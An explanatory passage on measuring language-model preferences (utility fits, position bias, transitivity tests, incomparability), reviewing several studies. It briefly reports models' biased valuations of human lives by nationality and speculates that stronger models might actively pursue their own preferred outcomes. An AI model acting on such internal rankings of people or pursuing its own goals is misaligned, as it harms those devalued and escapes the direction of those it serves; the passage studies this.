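Under both formulas, the language model chooses each of two outcomes half the time if their average utilities are equal, and it chooses the one with the higher average more often as the gap between the averages grows.

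### A number for every option

Suppose we ask a language model about the three careers from the small-improvement test: law (L), law with a small pay rise (L⁺) and music (M). It nearly always chooses L⁺ over L, but chooses M over either law career half the time. The Bradley–Terry utilities that best fit these answers are about 0.58 for L⁺, 0 for M and −0.58 for L.

| Comparison | Observed frequency | Predicted frequency |
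|---|---|---|
| L⁺ over L | 90% | 76% |
| L⁺ over M | 50% | 64% |
| M over L | 50% | 64% |

In the best fit, each option's predicted frequencies have the same total as its observed frequencies. For L⁺, both totals are 140 per cent. The fit ranks L⁺ above M and M above L, although the answers show no preference between music and either legal career.

We would expect this pattern if law and music were incomparable and the language model picked between them at random. The formula can't represent incomparability, because it gives every option a number and so ranks every pair. The procedure therefore assumes completeness and can't test it, whatever answers the model gives.

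We might notice the problem from the predictions in the table, which are all 14 points out. But with Thurstone's formula, we can get an almost perfect fit by giving music a very large variance. If L⁺ and L have means of 0.64 and −0.64 and variances of 0.5, and M has a mean of 0 and a variance of 100, the predicted frequencies are 90, 53 and 53 per cent. A gap in the ranking then looks like a highly variable utility for music.

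This works only when there is a single music option. If we add a better music career, M⁺, which the language model reliably chooses over M but not over L or L⁺, no single scale can closely fit all the frequencies. Some tests therefore look for several orderings.

A single scale also implies an exact exchange rate between any two goods. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve, U(N) = a·ln N + b, to the utility of N units of each good and calculated how many units of one good were worth one unit of another. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If the model's preferences were incomplete, there might be a wide range of rates at which it preferred neither side of the trade, as with Mira's marbles and matchsticks, but the calculation would still produce a single number.

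### Decisiveness as a sign of completeness

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models released in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. The more capable models chose the same outcome more consistently when the researchers repeated a question or changed the order of the options. The researchers interpret this trend as "a form of emerging completeness".

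Decisiveness and completeness are different, however. A language model that found all 500 outcomes equally good would have complete preferences but would not be decisive at all. A model with a fixed habit for choosing between options it can't compare could also be decisive about them, as Ines is when she follows the cautious rule. Mazeika and colleagues call decisiveness a proxy and acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent or just randomly arranged.

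They therefore also looked for cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples were cyclic. If a model had picked at random between each pair, about a quarter would have been, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons form a cycle. So random picks can't explain most of the answers. But cycles would also be rare if the model had a consistent habit for settling incomparable pairs, or if only a few pairs were incomparable, since most triples would then contain none.

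### Always picking the first option

Even capable language models sometimes choose by position. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose.

They illustrate this by asking GPT-4o to choose between a car and various sums of money.

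| Sum offered | Money listed first | Car listed first |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | car | car |
| $3,000 | money | car |
| $10,000 | money | money |

At $3,000, GPT-4o picks the first option in both orders. It has a clear preference at the other two sums, so its choices at $3,000 don't mean that it lacks preferences altogether. Mazeika and colleagues found that across many models, the fitted utilities predicted new choices better when the researchers averaged the choices over both orders. Averaging turns a pattern of always picking the first option into an even split, which is how the formula represents indifference.

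Neither finding rules out incomparability. The game-show contestant, who can't rank her gamble against a range of sums, would behave just like GPT-4o if she always took the first option within that range. The steps from $3,000 to $1,000 and $10,000 are far too large for a small-improvement test. A better test would offer $3,100, because if GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, it should choose the money in both orders. It would also be quite a coincidence if a car were worth exactly $3,000 to it, and Mazeika and colleagues describe the answer as a lack of strong opinion about "intermediate trade-offs", which suggests a range of sums. Averaging produces an even split whether the options are equally good or incomparable, so the improved fit doesn't show which they are.

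However, a model with complete preferences could also choose by position over a range of sums. Buchanan and Foster provide evidence of this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026). In June 2026 they asked twelve language models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. Seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect: two versions each of Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, and Ministral 3. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

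A language model gives every possible next word or symbol a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. At the standard setting,

P(i) = e^u(i) / Σ e^u(j),

where u(i) is the score of symbol i and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. For two options this reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. With open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores directly and didn't have to estimate them from repeated answers.

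They treat the gap between the scores for "A" and "B" as the sum of a position bonus and a difference in utility. Swapping the portfolios reverses the sign of the utility difference but leaves the bonus unchanged, so subtracting one gap from the other and halving the result gives the utility difference. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, the bonus for the first position averaged 1.38, and an extra percentage point of return was worth about 0.63. If two portfolios are equally risky, whichever is listed first therefore scores higher until their returns differ by a little over two points. If their returns start equal, a one-point improvement to either would not change which answer is more likely, even if the model's preferences were complete. In a small-improvement test based only on the most likely answer, the position bonus could therefore look like incomparability.

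The order in which the portfolios were listed mattered most when they were close in value. Among the open-weight models, order decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It decided 14 per cent of the comparisons in which the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk, and 42 per cent of the comparisons in which the fitted utilities were equal. These results support Mazeika and colleagues' view that order effects appear where preferences are weak. They also undermine Buchanan and Foster's remark that position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only between identical portfolios. Order decided some choices between portfolios that differed in both return and risk.

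When Buchanan and Foster told four of the models to reason before answering, the position bonus grew in all four, both in absolute terms and relative to the weight on return.

### Three measures called completeness

Buchanan and Foster include completeness among six tests of rationality. They measure it as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options offered, which for two options is P(A) + P(B). Gemma 4 scored 1.000, and the larger Llama 3.1 scored 0.758 because it gave about a quarter of its probability to other words or symbols. This index mostly measures whether a language model follows the instructions about how to answer, rather than how decisive it is. A model that answered "A" or "B" at random would score 1, and a model with clear preferences would score 0 if it began every answer with an asterisk.

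Tak and colleagues use a third measure. They ask the model each question with the options in both orders, and count a violation of completeness if the answer changes with the order or if the model responds that it can't decide or that the options are incomparable. They tested several families of models, including Qwen 3 and Olmo 3, and found that models that reason before answering satisfied the four expected utility axioms more often overall.

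The instructions allow three answers, "A", "B" or "Indifferent", so a language model can report incomparability only by disobeying them. "Indifferent" may therefore cover much more than indifference. Asked to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, Qwen 3 went back and forth in its written reasoning over the missing interest rate, repeated that the answer was unclear, and answered "Indifferent". Asked to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote that an AI cannot receive money and again answered "Indifferent". The first answer looks more like indecision, and the second like doubt about whether the question applies.

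The next table shows how the three measures would treat a language model that behaved in the same way on every question.

| Behaviour | Decisiveness | Answer on the menu | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent, and always picks "A" | lowest score | full marks | fails |
| Can't compare the options, and always picks "A" | lowest score | full marks | fails |
| Can't compare the options, but picks the same one by habit | highest score | full marks | passes |
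| Says that it can't compare the options | depends on the scoring | fails | fails |

The first two rows are identical, although only the first model has complete preferences. The third model has incomplete preferences and passes every test.

Buchanan and Foster's results for Gemma 4 show that a model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Gemma 4 put essentially all its probability on the permitted answers, so its completeness score was perfect. But when two portfolios had equal fitted utilities, it picked the same position 36 per cent of the time after their order was swapped. Tak and colleagues would count each such pair as a violation of completeness, while Mazeika and colleagues would count it as indifference. Buchanan and Foster also tested whether the model treats identical options alike, and Gemma 4 scored 0.000 because it gave nearly all its probability to one label when both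 options were the same portfolio.

The wording of a question can also change the fitted utilities. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios in a compact table, the estimated risk aversion of the smaller Llama 3.1 fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is nearly risk-neutral. Each wording produced a complete ranking, but the two rankings imply different trade-offs between risk and return.

### An independence test with the goal supplied

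Tak and colleagues also test independence. They ask a language model to choose between two options, then mix each with the same third option and check whether its choice changes. In their example, the mixed options are a 67 per cent chance of $30 and a 67 per cent chance of $20, each with $10 otherwise.

The prompt instructs the model to maximise its monetary gain. Anyone who ranks lotteries by expected payout satisfies independence, so a model that follows this instruction and gets the arithmetic right will pass, whatever it would have chosen without the instruction. The example is also too easy to reveal the Allais pattern, because the first lottery is better than the second for anyone who likes money, including people who make Allais-type choices. A more informative test would use gambles like Kahneman and Tversky's and leave out the instruction.

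Tak and colleagues gave the instruction because their test requires the options to have a known order. They also have evidence that the instruction may not have made much difference for some models. When they didn't state a goal and offered the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected payout began to exceed the sure sum. A model that behaves this way would choose the riskier gamble in both of their problems, which is consistent with independence.

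### Predicting answers but not effort

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, June 2026) reports the most direct test of what these utilities predict. The study covered seven language models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Zhou and Ackerman fitted Thurstone utilities to each model's choices about four kinds of outcome. Three involved saving various numbers of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. The fourth was political policies.

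Across the 28 combinations of model and outcome type, the utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices that Zhou and Ackerman had held back from the fit, with a low of 88.9 per cent. This is strong evidence that the answers follow a stable pattern, but the ranking could still have gaps. If a model picked at random in 11 per cent of the comparisons, and the scale predicted all its other choices, the accuracy would still be about 94 per cent. Many of the comparisons were also easy, since they set a large number of lives against a small one. Average accuracy was lowest, at 92.1 per cent, for policies, which had no numbers of lives to compare.

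The scoring also hides any refusal to compare. Zhou and Ackerman counted any answer other than "A" or "B" as half a vote for each option, so a model that replied that two policies were incomparable would have looked indifferent between them.

They then tested whether the language models would work harder for outcomes with high utility. They asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and said that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

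| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome, against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for maximum effort, against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" at the task, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2 per cent is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Asking the models to make an effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the difference. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before they wrote the essays helped. The models did no better work for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than for a competition with no stated outcome.

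The models' work got worse when the promised outcomes were harmful, so they did not simply ignore the outcomes. But Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect may reflect that training and not the models' own rankings.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences of this kind do not act as incentives. How much this matters depends on what we mean by a preference. If a preference is a judgement that one outcome is better, a language model could have one without working harder to bring that outcome about, just as a translator may do equally careful work for a charity she admires and one she doesn't. The models did show a preference in the sense of a disposition to choose, because they chose between the outcomes directly. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more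 than 60 per cent of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But these answers are still choices of outcome, and the fitted scale predicts such choices much better than it predicts anything else the models have done.

Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced models because of cost, and the other three papers also used older or smaller models. These results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, which might pursue their preferred outcomes more actively.

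## Telling noise, indifference and incomparability apart when a model's answers vary

A language model that picks law over music one time and music over law another may have made a random error. It may also be indifferent, be choosing based on the position of the options, or be unable to rank the two. A fitted utility scale reduces all of these to a choice frequency. To tell them apart, we have to look at the individual answers before averaging them.

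### What changes the answers

A model's answers can vary because of random sampling, the wording of the question, the order and labels of the options, and any role that the prompt assigns.

Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, told 59 versions of language models that labels such as ZK, MP, RV and QT meant nothing, then asked them to choose among the labels. One version of Cohere's Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, regardless of its position in the list. Grok 3 picked the first label all 50 times. Because the order kept changing, it chose each label between 9 and 16 times, so its choices would look random if only the labels were counted. Across all the models, choices among labels were significantly uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests.

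To separate these effects from sampling, Satla and Nagaraj also repeated some prompts exactly. They gave 41 versions 60 reasoning questions, then relabelled the options, reordered them, or changed nothing. In one group of 18 versions, relabelling changed about 7 more answers per hundred than exact repetition did, and reordering about 8 more. In another group of 13, both differences were smaller than one answer per hundred. Average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly both before and after relabelling, but 11 of its answers changed, including five that went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right. Repeating the prompt unchanged altered four answers.

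### Strong stochastic transitivity

One way to look for structure in varying answers is to compare the choice frequencies for different pairs. Strong stochastic transitivity is a condition on p(a, b), the probability that the model chooses a over b. If p(a, b) and p(b, c) are both at least one half, p(a, c) must be at least as large as the larger of them. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives the intuition that if a ranks above b, a should beat any third option at least as often as b does.

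Any single utility scale with the same amount of random noise on every option satisfies this condition. If a is above b and b is above c, the gap between a and c is at least as large as either of the other gaps, and a larger gap makes the better option more likely to be chosen.

A mixture of rankings can break the condition. Suppose a model ranks a above b above c 60 per cent of the time, and b above c above a the other 40 per cent.

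| Comparison | Ranking a, b, c (60%) | Ranking b, c, a (40%) | Overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | yes | no | 60% |
| b over c | yes | yes | 100% |
| a over c | yes | no | 60% |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the model to choose a over c every time, so the observed frequency is 40 percentage points too low. The majority choices still form a ranking, with a first and c last. They satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which requires only that the model choose a over c at least half the time. A researcher who looked only for cycles would therefore miss the violation of strong stochastic transitivity.

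The strong condition works like a small-improvement test for frequencies. The imaginary model chose law with a pay rise (L⁺) over law (L) 90 per cent of the time, but chose evenly between music (M) and either legal career. Applied to L⁺, L and M in that order, the condition requires the model to choose L⁺ over M at least 90 per cent of the time. The model violates it by choosing L⁺ over M only half the time.

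Strong stochastic transitivity does not hold for every model with a single scale, however. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.1, 0.1 and 100. Under their formula, the best outcome beats the middle one 99 per cent of the time but beats the worst only 58 per cent of the time. A violation of strong stochastic transitivity therefore rules out a single scale with equal noise, but not one whose noise varies between outcomes. A cycle in the true frequencies would rule out both, because under either formula the outcome with the higher average utility wins at least half the time.

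### Evidence for several orderings

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the condition on seven open-weight models, including GPT-OSS 20B, DeepSeek-R1 14B and two versions each of Gemma and Qwen. The tasks were to compare 50 jokes by how funny they were, 50 people by whom a runaway car should hit, 50 American cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. Two of the joke prompts told the model it was a comedian.

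For each set of three items, the researchers measured how far the frequencies fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, then averaged the shortfalls. To estimate how large a shortfall chance alone would produce, they found the best-fitting single scale without assuming a particular formula and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it.

The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one in nearly all combinations of model and task. The difference remained significant when each prompt and order was analysed separately, so it did not come only from pooling different prompts. The typical excess varied greatly. It was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities. Some violations were full cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but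 strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

The control for labels is weaker than the controls for prompt and order. According to the published procedure, the researchers drew two random letters for each pair of items and used them for every question about that pair. This keeps a favoured letter from helping the same item throughout the experiment, but the letter can still bias the result for a single pair. Given the label preferences that Satla and Nagaraj found, some of the apparent intransitivity may come from the letters. Drawing new letters for every question would show whether it does.

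Chawla and colleagues propose that each model mixes several orderings. In their formula, the probability of choosing i over j is

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)) ].

The model uses ordering k with probability πₖ, and θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ordering. With probability αₖ, it chooses either item with equal probability, whatever their scores. Because αₖ is the same for every pair, the formula cannot single out particular pairs as incomparable.

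They summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and about 1.96 for a 60–40 mixture. On the car dilemmas, this number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and it was 2.6 for people's answers to the same dilemmas. The ordering with the most weight in people's answers, 59 per cent, favoured children and pregnant women, while another, with 26 per cent, favoured doctors and executives over them.

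To check that the extra orderings did more than fit noise, the researchers held back all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, the mixture predicted the answers at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

The mixture does not explain all the intransitivity, though. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the fit gave only one ordering, although the excess shortfall was 7.7 points, among the largest in the study. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several orderings from noise that is correlated across items. The figure of 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 is close to the maximum of five they allowed, where their method was less reliable on simulated data.

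### Do models rank moral principles?

A second test gives less support to mixtures. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick which of two acts was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. In one act, a boy throws rocks at cows; in another, a former general says he would never buy an American product. They used six groups of acts, from severe to mild, and showed every pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 comparisons across the five models. They turned off reasoning and read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random sampling did not affect the results.

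| Requirement | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking predicts the more likely answer for every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking predicts every answer with at least 90% probability | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings gives exactly the observed probabilities | 13 of 60 |

Wasson and colleagues regard this structure as weak and unstable. But 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce, because deciding each of the 21 comparisons by coin toss would yield a ranking only 0.24 per cent of the time.

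The effect of order is a better reason for doubt. Reversing the two acts changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 cases. In one, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and the second mildest in the other. If the principles always appear in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first act will even appear to have a perfectly consistent ranking, and that ranking will reverse when the order is reversed.

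Averaging each model's 12 sets of probabilities concealed this instability. On the averages, four of the five models satisfied both the single-ranking and the mixture requirement, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's averages passed the mixture test, although none of its 12 sets had. An average of mixtures is also a mixture, so if every set passes this test, their average must too. But averaging can make a model fail the single-ranking test. Wasson and colleagues give an example in which two sets of answers each follow a ranking but their average contains a cycle.

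Only 13 sets fitted a mixture, but this is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' result, because several orderings can predict a model's answers better than one even if neither account is exactly right. The mixture test is very strict. If a model chooses x over y 99 per cent of the time, and y over z 99 per cent of the time, any mixture of rankings must put x above z at least 98 per cent of the time. A model that chose x over z only 91 per cent of the time would fail, although a single ranking would predict its answers very well. Llama 4 failed in this way for one group of acts. A Bradley–Terry scale is also a kind of mixture of rankings, so neither of the formulas that Chawla and colleagues compared can exactly fit a set that fails the test.

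### Why several orderings are not yet incomparability

A model may have complete preferences on every occasion but rank the options differently from one occasion to the next. Suppose it always prefers a career with a pay rise to the same career without one. Half the time it ranks law above music, regardless of which comes with a rise, and half the time it ranks music above law in the same way. It then chooses law over music half the time, whichever comes with a rise. We would see the same frequencies if it found law and music incomparable and tossed a coin for each question.

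The factual tasks show why a mixture of orderings alone is not enough to conclude that any options are incomparable. Two of the orderings that Chawla and colleagues found for DeepSeek-R1 14B rank Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities, but the most common one ranks it 41st. Denver has a definite population, so these orderings reflect confusion about a fact. Orderings of careers could likewise reflect confusion about what the careers involve.

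We could still count only the preferences that all the orderings share, as in expected multi-utility. For the model with the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a, that leaves only a preference for b over c. But weighting the rankings 60–40 would give a complete ranking, and we can't tell from the frequencies whether the partial or the complete ranking better describes what the model prefers.

### Asking the model whether it can rank two options

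Asking a model directly whether a pair of options is unranked works only if the model can recognise such pairs. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) found that models often fail to do this even when the prompt states all the relevant preferences. The paper tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B.

In one task, the prompt gives someone's ranking of single items and asks which of two bundles she prefers. If she ranks pizza, sushi, tacos and soup in that order, we can infer that she prefers pizza and tacos to sushi and soup, because each item in the first bundle is better than its counterpart in the second, but we can't infer how she ranks pizza and soup against sushi and tacos. The models answered nearly all questions correctly when the preference could be inferred. When it couldn't, they identified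 the answer as undetermined at most 20 per cent of the time, and usually not at all. They almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when the other bundle had more than 20 items, and their answers rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

In a second task, the model gets a list of comparisons among 100 items and has to determine whether one item is preferred to another. The answer follows only if a chain of comparisons connects the two items. The next table gives accuracy with 150 comparisons. The multiple-choice version includes the option "there is not enough information to decide".

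| Model | No chain, open question | No chain, multiple choice | Long chain, open question | Long chain, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

With the extra option, every model identified all the unranked pairs correctly, but Claude also began to choose it for pairs it had previously ranked correctly. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS were good at reporting unranked pairs partly because they stopped following long chains too early.

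These tasks concern another person's preferences, and the right answer is that the prompt does not determine them. That is different from saying that the person finds the options incomparable. A model might be better at reporting its own preferences. Still, the results give two reasons to distrust answers to a direct question. A confident ranking may rest on an unstated rule, such as comparing only the best items, and a model may say "I can't rank them" because that answer was on the list.

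Other studies confirm that how often models give such answers depends heavily on the set-up. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness. The models gave one of these answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. A model with a complete ranking in each context could naturally answer "Depends", so that answer is not evidence of incomparability.

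By contrast, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that older models rarely chose to toss a coin between two patients, although people often did. Changing the option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most of them. Training on about 4,000 human decisions made four smaller models choose the coin toss much more often, but in over 60 per cent of the cases where they chose it, the person had picked a patient. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that adding a "Skip" option rarely shifted models' preferences by more than five percentage points.

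### An illustrative test

A better test would combine such questions with small improvements. Here is one possible design, using the two careers.

1. Check that the model notices the improvement, by asking it to choose between the legal career and the same career with $1,000 more.
2. Ask it to choose between law and music in both orders, with several paraphrases and new random labels each time. Repeat some prompts exactly to measure sampling noise.
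3. Raise the legal salary by $1,000 at a time and ask again. Then do the same with the musical salary.
4. Repeat the questions with three more answers available: "equally good", "I can't rank them" and "it depends".
5. Analyse each order and paraphrase separately before averaging anything.

Suppose that when two law jobs differ by $1,000 in salary, the model normally chooses the better-paid one 90 per cent of the time, and that its answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The second column below gives the percentage of choices for law over music, averaged over both orders of the options, for rises in the law salary from $0 to $4,000.

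| Explanation | Law chosen at rises of $0, $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 | Effect of swapping the order | Better-paid law job chosen over the other | Expected use of the extra answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, with music worth $500 more | 25, 75, 96, 100, 100 | none | 90% | rare |
| Indifference | 50, 90, 99, 100, 100 | none | 90% | "equally good", only before the rise |
| Position default worth $3,500 | 50, 50, 52, 63, 88 | usually reverses the choice up to $3,000 | 50% | no clear prediction |
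| Incomparability below $4,000, with random picks | 50, 50, 50, 50, 90 | none | 90% | "I can't rank them", up to $3,000 |
| Two complete rankings, with law or music worth $3,500 more | 50, 50, 52, 63, 88 | none | 90% | "it depends" |

Noise and indifference are easy to distinguish from the rest, because with either one the first rise or two should almost settle the choice. The position default, when averaged over order, gives the same results as a mixture of the two complete rankings, because listing law first has the same effect as adding $3,500 to its value and listing music first has the same effect as subtracting $3,500. We can separate them only by looking at the results for each order.

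A model might also find the careers incomparable and pick whichever comes first. Its choices between law and music would then reverse with the order, as they would under the ordinary position default. But a position bonus that is the same for every question should also outweigh a $1,000 raise within law. So if the model reliably takes the better-paid legal job in both orders but chooses between law and music by position, a constant bonus can't explain its answers.

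Incomparability is still not the only explanation. A model with a complete ranking may also rely more on position, or make more errors, when a comparison is difficult. If each $1,000 changes how often the model chooses one career over the other by only five percentage points, from 50 per cent to 55 and then 60, the results will look flat in a small experiment. Having an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a true frequency of 55 per cent from 50 per cent requires about 800 independent answers at one salary. Failing to detect a violation of transitivity is similarly weak evidence that the model has a ranking. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) therefore reverses the usual test. It assumes that transitivity fails and tests whether the data refute this.

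Random picks and a mixture of complete rankings are harder to tell apart because they can produce the same choice frequencies. One possible test is to ask four different law–music questions in a single conversation. A model that adopts one ranking for the whole conversation should choose the same career all four times, while a model that tosses a coin for each question will do so only one time in eight. But a model that picks at random the first time may then repeat its choice to be consistent.

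A fixed habit is even harder to detect. A model that can't rank the careers but always chooses music until law pays $4,000 more makes the same choices as one that values music at $3,500 more than law and never makes an error. Only their answers when they may decline to choose could distinguish the two, and researchers can't encourage careful answers by paying a model, as they do with people.
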